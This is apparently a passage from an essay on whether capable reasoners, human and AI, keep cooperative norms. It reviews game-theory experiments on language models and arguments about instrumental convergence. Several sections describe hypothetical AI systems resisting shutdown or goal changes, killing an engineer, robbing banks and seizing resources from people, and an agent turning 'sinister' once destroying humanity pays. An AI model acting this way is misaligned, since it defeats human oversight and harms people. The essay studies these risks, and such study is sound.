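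Most of this gap came from small lapses that added up. People in the low-scoring groups more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues count this as an error because it was not the best move under any strategy they identified in the data. High scorers were, if anything, more likely to defect in response to a defection. When asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers, so intelligence seems to have helped people carry out a profitable strategy without making them kinder.

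The researchers also ran sessions with w at 0.5, for 54 high scorers and 56 low scorers. Cooperation was low in both groups, leaving aside one of the four high-scoring sessions, in which it rose. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever w is at least 0.08, so the high scorers could have sustained it. But the researchers estimate that about 62% of them always defected by the late matches, and with so many defectors, reciprocating earned slightly less than always defecting. High scorers had no general inclination to cooperate, and they did not escape mutual defection once most of the people around them expected it.

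In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. This fits the lapse explanation, since the low scorers fell behind only in games that offered a small immediate gain followed by a larger loss. Personality had different effects. In sessions sorted by conscientiousness, the more conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were warier of trusting a partner. More agreeable people cooperated more at first, but the difference faded.

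These results come from students who played against people of similar ability without knowing it. In a further 110 people not sorted by score, cooperation rose among both the higher and the lower scorers, and their earnings converged, so the more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others. This may depend on players not knowing how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less intelligent.

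There is less evidence about people who deal with each other only once. Proto and colleagues mention a one-off trust game run by Stephen Burks and others. One player can hand over money, and the second decides how much to give back. More intelligent people handed over more when they moved first. When they moved second, they gave back more if the first player had been generous and less if not. A purely selfish second mover would return nothing, so the more intelligent second movers behaved less like purely selfish players than the others did. But in the one-off prisoner's dilemmas that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, people cooperated less as they gained experience.

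### Language models in a single round

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models cooperate less than language models that answer directly. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, which makes them better at mathematics and planning, so the finding is evidence against the idea that better reasoning leads to cooperation in general.

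The researchers began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in a public goods game played once by groups of four. The game doubled each contribution and split it equally among the four players, so a contributor got back half of what she put in. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered in a single step. When the researchers made it work through five or six sub-questions first, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

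They then compared four pairs of models, each pair from the same company, and ran 100 trials of each game with each model. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
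| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. Of the four comparisons, the Claude one best isolates the effect of reasoning, which was small, because it switches reasoning on within a single model. In the other pairs, the companies also trained the two models differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But the experiments on GPT-4o also used a single model and found a large drop. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so not every model that answers directly cooperates as much as GPT-4o.

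Reasoning affected punishment less consistently. When the models could pay to punish a player who had treated somebody else badly, GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart in the same game.

Li and Shirado compare these results with a study by David Rand and colleagues, which found that people who decided quickly contributed more than those who took their time. Researchers still dispute how to interpret this finding. The evidence from the one-off games is fairly clear that language models cooperate less when they reason more, as game theory would predict for a player who cares only about points.

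### Language models in repeated games

The same researchers also had groups of four, drawn from GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned about 3,930 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned about 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, but in groups with two of each, cooperation settled below 50%.

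Li and Shirado gave o1 little reason to consider the future, which it seems to have overlooked in these groups. They did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain, to keep them from relying on what they had read about repeated games. The experiment therefore shows how o1 behaves over ten rounds, but not how it would reason about a future it knew to be likely.

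*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with fines. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let its members reward and punish one another. It then decided how many tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each agent could earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully, and 40 if none contributed.

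The models that answer directly contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) on average, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in between. People contributed 18.3 in the human experiment that the researchers based the game on. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2, and each put in a quarter of its tokens or less in more than half of its choices. The contributions of a third reasoning model, o3-mini, rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

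More reasoning by the same model went with more cooperation in this experiment, which fits poorly with the paper's title. But the extra reasoning did not raise o3-mini's earnings. At high effort it earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Fines may explain much of this, since at high effort o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model in the study. The game also gave agents new labels in every round, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate later against a particular free rider. Outside the group with fines, an agent that contributed nothing risked little in the next round.

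It would be fairer to test foresight by telling a model how likely another round is and seeing whether it adjusts. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this in a series of tournaments with the merchant's payoffs, telling the models the chance that a match would end after each round. Each of the main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat, and of two language models. Over five phases, everyone played everyone else, and the strategies that scored best gained copies at the expense of the rest. The table gives each model's rate of cooperation.

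| Probability of another round (w) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | not tested | not tested | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, cooperation can be sustained only if w is at least 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as this predicts, cooperating most of the time in long matches and almost never in short ones. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when w was 0.25, and it had died out of that tournament by the third phase. At the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting held the other eight.

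Of the results on language models, this one comes closest to the conditional prediction about the merchant. When the game was likely to continue for many rounds, Google's more capable model cooperated more than its predecessor, and it scored better against one standard strategy as a result. When the game was likely to end soon, it stopped cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran a tournament at w = 0.9 in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku faced one another and two other strategies, and all three models cooperated more than 90% of the time. But they ran each of the main conditions only once, so luck may have affected which strategies survived. They also compared models from different companies and generations, which differ in more than reasoning skill.

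Newer models have not converged on one way of playing. *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven companies, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the same prompt for every model, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Some models defected throughout, some were still cooperating at the end, and others cooperated until near the end and then defected. If capable reasoners agreed on what to do in a repeated dilemma, the range should be much narrower.

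*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80, in four games. Without explicit reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma however many past rounds it could see, and Llama-4-Scout cooperated in nearly every round. Other models cooperated much less reliably. In some games, their behaviour varied widely between runs without reasoning, while with reasoning, the breakdowns in cooperation looked more like systematic retaliation. Reasoning may therefore make a model respond more to what its partner has done. This would help cooperation with a reliable partner but harm it once somebody has defected.

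### Whether the choices show what a model wants

A person who gives up money to help a stranger probably cares about the stranger, or about being decent. It is harder to conclude this about a language model that gives up points, because it has no use for them. Whether a model is even trying to earn points depends on its instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, so a model that defected when w was 0.25 was following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not mention a goal, so the free-riding in their study is better evidence of how a model behaves by default. But a reasoning model may have read the rules as a maths problem in which the aim was to maximise the payoff.

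Other details of wording matter too. In one trial of Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o wrote itself a list of sub-questions to work through, ending with a step about ensuring its self-interest. A list that ended by considering the group might have led to a different answer. But wording cannot explain why models given the same prompt behaved differently. Those differences more likely reflect how each company trained its models.

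A model may also cooperate because cooperative answers are common in its training, regardless of the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested this with a harmony game, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is best for both. Selfish and generous players should therefore always cooperate, but models without reasoning did so only about 60% of the time. Neither selfishness nor concern for others explains their defections, so a high rate of cooperation from such models in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that they value cooperation.

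Models' training on game theory makes the repeated games hard to interpret. The merchant's payoffs are the standard ones, and a model has probably read many times that tit for tat did well with them. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory would not help much in their tournaments, because the length of a match was uncertain and no earlier text described matches between these models. That is a fair point about the details, but a model could still have learned the general lesson to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones. Li and Shirado avoided this problem by hiding the repetition, but then the model could not consider the future rounds it was supposed to reason about.

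The models' explanations help only a little. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 of them and found that models often discussed the length of the match and the opponent's likely strategy. They conclude that this reasoning influenced the choices. In one example, Gemini defected partly because the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round (w = 0.75). This sounded like strategic reasoning, but defecting was the worse move. Against its opponent, a forgiving version of tit for tat, cooperating from then on would have been worth at least 9 points on average, and constant defection about 6 if Gemini had also defected in the previous round.

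Low stakes also limit what the human experiments can show. In the study by Proto and colleagues, each unit was worth 0.4 pence, so a player gained less than a penny by cheating a cooperative partner. A student who cooperated may have been following a good strategy, or may have thought the extra money wasn't worth the unpleasantness.

None of the repeated prisoner's dilemmas let players hide a defection from their partner. Hume's sensible knave would cooperate with a watchful partner as long as he benefited, so he would look like one of the high scorers. To tell him apart from an honest player, an experimenter could make the partner's loss look like bad luck in some rounds, so that players could defect unseen, and then check whether better reasoners defected more often in those rounds.

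## The argument that almost any capable agent would adopt cooperative norms

Experiments on students and chatbots show how particular reasoners behave. A more ambitious argument holds that any agent that has goals and plans well would keep cooperative norms, whatever its goals were. It relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for many of the same instrumental goals. Those who developed the thesis mostly used it to predict harmful behaviour.

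### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system would have unless something explicitly counteracted them.

Omohundro's main example, which he develops in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. If an engineer keeps trying, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It would resist a change that made it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would pay for tutors, so it has a reason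 to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want to improve its own design, since an improvement uses resources once and helps in every later game.

The robot would seek power and survival because it expects to win more games with them. It does not have to enjoy power or fear death, and a robot that wanted to prove theorems would reach similar conclusions.

Many systems have no explicit goal to reason from. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) addresses this with the expected utility theorem from economics. Roughly, an agent must act as if it were maximising the average value of some score, given its beliefs, or others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive round in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro thinks a system that could rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses and end up with a clear goal. Bostrom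 thinks the pressure to do so is limited, because an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent.

Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He claims that achieving them would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Their value therefore depends on an agent's situation as well as its final goals. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons, even though the looms made cloth more efficiently. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything within reach may find nothing left to acquire. Bostrom adds that if an agent might face others as powerful as itself, strategic considerations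 complicate its reasons for pursuing these goals in ways that nobody fully understands.

Nick Bostrom dislikes calling convergent instrumental goals "drives", because the word suggests an urge. He points out that people don't normally have an urge to file a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. Paying taxes is a cooperative norm, and people with very different aims comply with it for much the same reason. If paying taxes is a convergent instrumental goal, perhaps keeping promises is too.

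### Adding cooperation to the list

The argument for including cooperative norms goes roughly like this:

1. A capable agent will do whatever best serves its final goals.
2. Whatever an agent wants, other agents can usually help it or get in its way.
3. An agent gets more help and less obstruction by keeping cooperative norms than by breaking them.
4. Therefore, almost any capable agent will keep cooperative norms, whatever its final goals.

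The first premise is close to a definition of a capable agent, and the second is hard to deny in any world with other agents. Most of the dispute is about the third. If the third premise is only about honesty as a general policy, the knave already accepts it. To show that the merchant will pay the roofer, the premise would have to be true of that particular debt, and in the story it isn't.

The conclusion is about what agents will do and have reason to do. It leaves open whether a rule that served almost any agent would be morally right for that reason.

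### Ethics as an attractor

The AI researcher Mark Waser made this argument in reply to Omohundro. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser, 2008), he called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards once it is close enough, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) quotes and disputes Waser's claim.

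Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, divides Waser's claim into two parts: societies without some form of ethical, cooperative behaviour are unlikely to survive unless they adopt it, and a new society is likely to develop it as it grows. Goertzel accepts something like this for agents of roughly equal ability but doubts it where abilities are very unequal.

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) again argues that an agent with enough foresight will realise it cannot ignore everyone else for long before they band together to attack it. He offers human beings as proof that advanced intelligence need not be sociopathic. They do prove that, but one cooperative species is weak evidence about almost all possible agents, especially since its members have always depended on one another.

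Goertzel points out that a system can have more than one attractor, and the population of tit for tat players and constant defectors described earlier has two. Cooperation spreads from most starting mixtures, but an agent that joins a population of defectors gains nothing by being the first to cooperate. The claim is also about societies rather than individual agents, and even in an honest town a merchant may do better by cheating.

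Goertzel's definition of an ethics raises a further difficulty for the argument. He says an agent has an ethics only if it does things that it believes will benefit others and that it would not do without the ethics. A machine that trades honestly because this gets it more paperclips would do so without an ethics, so its honesty does not count. Even if almost any capable agent would find honest trade useful, it would not follow that almost any would have an ethics in this sense.

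In 2010, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argued against Waser that a sufficiently powerful AI need not fear retaliation from weaker agents. Waser replied that many diverse minds work better than a single enormous one, so sociability will always win eventually. But he conceded that a badly designed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He also wrote that people's moral sense, not their rationality, holds them in check. He recommended giving machines emotions that could overrule their calculations and that they could not remove. This abandons much of his original argument, because designers would not need to protect cooperation from an agent's own reasoning if foresight reliably led agents to cooperate.

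### Coopetition

Omohundro also considered how agents with these drives might get along. In slides for a talk on economics, biology and AI, Omohundro (2009) used the term "co-opetition" for situations in which parties cooperate to create something of value and compete over how to divide it. The merchant and the roofer do this when they haggle. Both gain from a sound roof at any price between what it costs him and what it is worth to her, but within that range a higher price benefits him at her expense.

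He distinguishes three grounds for cooperation. Parties may be able to achieve more together, as in a lichen, where the fungus provides water and support and the algae photosynthesize. They may both want to avoid a costly conflict. Or at least one of them may care about the other. Only the third ground depends on goodwill, so agents with almost any goals could have the first two.

His examples also show that cooperation between two parties may not be good for anyone else. He describes the frequent flier programmes of competing airlines as cooperation, because they lock customers in and let the airlines raise prices. A predator and a gazelle both gain by avoiding a chase the gazelle would win, but the predator still eats the gazelles it can catch.

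*Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) imagines a conflict between intelligent agents that can alter their own physical structure. Each would make itself so complicated that its rivals had to waste resources on observing and predicting it. Omohundro calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction", and because it uses up resources on every side, all of the agents have a reason to prefer peace. He suggests that a weaker agent might survive alongside a stronger one, because some problems seem easier to pose than to solve. This depends on P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture in computer science which implies that, for some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

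A shared interest in peace does not guarantee it, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Omohundro seems to recognise this, because he asks in his slides whether agents of different power can coexist and whether designers would have to build cooperation in. He adds that every level of organisation needs a way to keep its parts cooperating. The body uses its immune system against cancer, and a society uses police and courts against criminals.

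### Trade under the law

In another version of the argument, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economic effects of AI, argues that an agent with odd goals would usually do better by trading within a legal system than by attacking it. A machine that wants paperclips can earn money, buy steel and rent a factory. If it tries to seize the factory, it has to defeat the owner and probably also everyone else who relies on the law to protect their property.

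Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related case for giving AI systems some legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts. They argue that without these rights, humans and AI systems might be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side has reason to attack the other, and that trade would give both a continuing interest in peace.

The merchant's payoffs show why such rights might matter. Suppose the town lets her trade but takes part of her earnings, so that an honest deal is worth less than 3 to her. Her other payoffs stay the same, the probability of another deal is 0.9, and anyone who discovers that she has cheated stops cooperating with her for good.

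| Her payoff from an honest deal | Chance of discovery needed to deter her |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 1.2 | certain discovery is not enough |

The less an agent gains from honest trade, the less it has to lose by getting caught cheating. An agent that could not keep anything it earned would have no commercial reason to be honest, so letting it own property could make everyone else safer. This seems a good argument for giving AI systems some legal rights, whether or not they deserve them, provided that the law can punish the systems that hold them.

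Barnett makes an exception for agents whose final goal is to break the norms. An agent that values broken contracts for their own sake would be one example, though such agents are presumably rare. Other goals can also conflict with the law. A machine that wants to cover an entire valley with paperclip factories has no objection to property rights, and it may buy farm after farm honestly. But if the last farmer refuses to sell at any price, the machine cannot reach its goal legally. It will obey the law only if it expects to lose more by taking the farm than the farm is worth to it.

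The legal argument is also narrower than the claim that almost any capable agent would cooperate. It applies only to agents under a working legal system, and people set up courts partly because cooperation was not reliable enough without them. Where there are no courts, or where an agent is beyond their reach, the same reasoning may not favor cooperation. This doesn't count against the proposal to grant rights, which is advice about how to make cooperation worthwhile.

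### A model of trading and taking

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to make the reasoning behind instrumental convergence exact. The world in their model consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the actions open to it there depend on the resources it commits. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on another. Only the final state of the world matters to it. Its utility is the sum of a score for each region,

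U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where s₁ is the final state of the first region, and so on. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. A machine that cared only about paperclips on the Moon would be indifferent to the merchant's town.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that yields new resources with no permanent loss of existing ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least as much. They prove three main results, all assuming that the agent can carry out a cheap lunch in some region without disrupting its plans elsewhere.

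- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best overall plans involves drawing resources from it.
- If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans involve drawing resources from the region.
- If the agent cares about the region, but no change there could cost it more than some amount Δ, the second result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

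The second result holds because the agent can replace any plan that leaves the region alone with one that collects the region's resources and uses them elsewhere. The agent is indifferent to the region, so its score there does not change. Its score elsewhere goes up, so the original plan was not the best.

In the paper's example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, and spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to another region of four bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it can turn all four of its own bits into 1s.

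A region is not much safer if this agent values it. The agent turns the bits there into 1s or burns them for use elsewhere, leaving at most one 0, so anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it.

The theorems don't specify how an agent gets its resources. Buying wool adds to an agent's resources just as stealing it does, so an agent that trades peacefully with every region could be consistent with all three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade and cooperate only while it gains more that way than by taking what it wants, by force or otherwise. They accept Waser's view for cases where trade is the easiest way to get resources.

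Suppose a region holds resources worth 10 to the agent, and trading with the inhabitants would bring it a net gain of 4. If the agent would lose 8 in fighting and lost trade by seizing everything, it would gain only 2 by force, so it trades. If that loss falls to 5, it would gain 5 by force, so it stops trading even though its goals haven't changed.

A powerful agent that can easily mine asteroids may still want what is on Earth as well, so the abundance of resources elsewhere in the universe does not show that it would leave Earth alone. One would have to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since each square metre of land gets around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times as much energy in plants and other living matter.

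The trade-off depends heavily on what counts as a resource. The paper's definition is broad enough to include technology, so it could perhaps include trust. The merchant needs the roofer's trust to cheat him, and if cheating uses up trust that she cannot recover, defaulting is not a cheap lunch and the theorems don't apply to it. If nobody finds out, she keeps the town's trust as well as the money, so under the model she should cheat, as the knave would.

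Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. The agent always finds the best plan, no matter how hard it is to find, and stands outside the world it acts on. Other agents appear only as part of a region whose reactions it can predict. The model therefore omits much of what mattered in earlier sections, such as partners who guess at one another's intentions or who punish even when doing so leaves them worse off. It clarifies why an agent would acquire resources, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often an agent would benefit from taking them in a world full of other planners.

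### Gallow's case against convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that most of the goals on Bostrom's list are convergent. He distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much of his time and would probably fail.

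The same distinction applies to cooperation. A good reputation is useful for almost any purpose, but that doesn't make it rational to protect it whatever that requires. The merchant wants the roofer to think well of her, but she also wants to keep his money, and his opinion will matter less to her once he leaves the country.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving each way the world could turn out a score, with higher scores for outcomes she would like more. He treats these scores as random and assumes that every outcome is equally likely to please her, that a score is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it, and that we can't infer anything about her score for one outcome from her scores for the others.

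With desires like these, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, because every set of desires that favours one has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. If she had to choose between paying the roofer and keeping his money, she would have a 50% chance of paying. Keeping the money would let her buy things, but those things may have nothing to do with her desires.

Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that Sia can pay, keep the money or toss a coin to decide, that the result of the toss is the only uncertainty, and that the numbers follow a bell curve. She has about a 30% chance of choosing the coin and a 35% chance of choosing each of the others. The coin is still the best option for some desires, since she may enjoy tossing it.

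Another bias is towards acts that give the agent more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that she will turn down the first. This differs from a bias towards survival. She would be more likely to play Russian roulette than to take a safe option if the safe option ended the game and surviving roulette gave her further choices.

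Of Sia's biases, the one towards keeping her present desires best supports Bostrom. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her present desires, she can have whichever prize she now prefers, but new desires would make her choose the first. The three possible results are the first prize with her present desires, the second prize with her present desires, and the first prize with new desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her present desires two times out of three.

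Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". He also warns that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow's result differs so much from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's partly because the agents in the two models want different kinds of things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cares only about how each region ends up, so it has no objection to any method of gathering resources. Gallow's agent, Sia, may care about anything, including which button she presses. Gallow thinks this assumption is more realistic, because an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to seize more computers.

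Gallow is right that most agents would not necessarily want resources just because almost any goal is possible. But the people the merchant will meet are unlikely to have desires drawn at random from all possible ones, since upbringing and experience shape what people want, just as training shapes AI systems. Gallow mentions this concern about training but sets it aside because he is testing an argument that treats desires as unpredictable. More energy and material will usually help an agent that wants to make large changes to the physical world and does not mind how. Convergence may therefore hold for a wide range of goals that people would recognise as ambitious, even if it fails for goals picked at random.

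### Predicting cooperation and acquisition together

These models make it difficult to argue that instrumental convergence leads agents to cooperate without accepting that it can also lead them to steal and kill. Omohundro writes that if others have resources, his systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". His chess robot will trade only when trade gets it the most resources for the least effort. He expects the overall effect of the drives to be quite negative, and recommends both giving AI systems cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them.

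Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. If people arranged matters so that it could calculate the most digits by promoting human welfare, it would behave well. But if it later found that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". A long record of cooperation would not rule this out, since the agent would have had the same goal throughout.

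If Gallow is right, we have less reason to expect that an agent with unknown goals will try to seize our steel, but also less reason to expect that it will want to buy steel from us or care whether we would sell it any. Someone who uses his results to dismiss the danger of acquisitive machines therefore cannot rely on convergence to predict that the same machines will trade honestly.

The biases Gallow finds don't clearly support cooperation either. Keeping a promise often leaves more deals open later, which might make Sia slightly more likely to keep it. But a stolen chest of silver could give her more choices than a good name in a small town. Her tendency to keep her present desires also makes her less likely to adopt honesty as a final goal, although Bostrom allows that an agent might do this to win deals that depend on trust.

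A defender of the cooperative conclusion could argue that trading for things nearly always leaves an agent better off than taking them. That may be true in most places where people now live, but it is a claim about those places, not about intelligence. Greater ability can also both raise the payoff from honesty and make cheating harder to detect. Suppose the merchant becomes better at business, so that an honest deal brings her 4 instead of 3 while cheating still brings her 5. With w at 0.9, the chance of discovery needed to deter her falls from 11% to about 4%. If she also becomes better at hiding her tracks and cuts the chance of discovery from 15% to 5%, she will still be honest, but if she cuts it to 2%, she will start to cheat.

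## When one party is much stronger than the others

Most of the reasons considered so far for keeping cooperative norms depend on what other people can do to the agent. The roofer can turn down the merchant's next job, and the town can shun or fine her. In section III of his *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". They could own nothing against our will, and only our compassion would protect them.

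This follows from Hume's view that the rules of justice get their authority from their usefulness and lapse where they have no use. After a shipwreck, a survivor may grab whatever will keep him afloat, no matter who owns it. An honest man who ends up among ruffians may arm himself with someone else's sword. If everyone had more than they could want, nobody would need property.

The case of the weak creatures differs from these in that the rules would be useless only to us. In the shipwreck the rules stop being useful to anyone, but the weak creatures would benefit enormously if we respected their property. Hume can ignore this benefit because he thinks a society requires some degree of equality, so the creatures do not belong to the public whose interests justify the rules.

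He says this is plainly our position with regard to animals, but he is more cautious about saying the same of human beings. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they conquered "tempted us to imagine" that we stood in the same relation to them, and led us to stop treating them even humanely. In many nations men have treated women almost as slaves, and men have the bodily strength to continue, but he thinks women can commonly break up the men's alliance. So the stronger party may overestimate its advantage, and some of its members may side with the weaker.

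### Why theories of mutual advantage have the same result

Some theories, including Gauthier's, ground norms in mutual advantage, meaning that a norm binds people because each of them does better when everyone keeps it than when nobody does. Under these theories, a norm does not bind a party strong enough to do better without it.

Suppose the merchant hires armed guards, so that when both sides defect she gets 4 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation still gives her 3, so she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would not cooperate here, because she cooperates only when she expects to get more than mutual defection would give her. Repeated dealings don't help either. The minimum probability of another deal needed to sustain cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), is now (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Even a smaller advantage makes cooperation harder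 to sustain. If mutual defection gave her 2, the probability of another deal would have to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5.

A defender of mutual advantage can accept this and say, as Hume does, that the theory explains only justice and that another part of morality protects the weak. But in Hume's account that protection comes from compassion, so a strong agent without compassion would have no motive, from justice or compassion, to spare the weak. Alternatively, the defender can point out that some of the strong care about some of the weak, so someone who hurts a baby has to deal with its parents. But this protects only those who have strong friends.

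### Goertzel and Waser on slavery

Goertzel uses the same problem to limit Waser's claim that societies tend towards ethical behaviour. In *Ethics as an Attractor*, he allows that oppression may be unstable among humans, because the oppressed have less power than their rulers but about the same natural ability, and will eventually revolt. He then imagines a society somewhat like the one in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which the more capable take control. They kill or recruit any able member of the lower class, and kill or expel any of their own who fall short. After some generations, people in each class would be under pressure to treat one another ethically, but the upper class would be under no pressure to treat the lower class that way. The stable outcome might then be that each class treats its own members ethically while the upper class exploits the lower. Goertzel thinks this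 is unlikely among humans, but points out that AI systems could differ far more than people do in design and computing power.

Waser replied that slavery was a counterexample. Slaves were an exploited underclass, and he thought slavery ended because it was economically inferior to cooperation in the long run, not because of revolt. Goertzel answered that, contrary to what racists believed, slaves had never been drastically less capable than their owners.

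Waser's history is open to doubt. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, did end slavery there by revolting, and a civil war ended it in the United States. His economic argument also needs more than the claim that free labour produces more. Suppose free workers produce 100 and their employer keeps 40, while enslaved workers produce 70 and their owner keeps 60. Slavery then produces less, but the owner is better off with it. The workers could use the extra 30 to compensate him for freeing them, but only if he first let them keep what they earned.

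I think Goertzel's answer is decisive against the example, though it does not prove his prediction. Freed slaves could produce more because they had abilities their owners had suppressed, and those abilities also made them dangerous. A party that really was far less capable would have less to offer if freed and less chance of winning if it fought. Nobody has observed such a gap between two groups that could both reason about ethics. Our treatment of livestock fits Goertzel's prediction rather well, but he sets animals aside because they do not meet his conditions for having an ethics.

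### Force or trade

In the previous section's example of a region's resources, force was certain to succeed. Suppose now that it may fail. Let W be the value of everything the stronger party could take, v its chance of success and c the cost of trying. Taking by force is better than trading when

vW − c > the value of trading.

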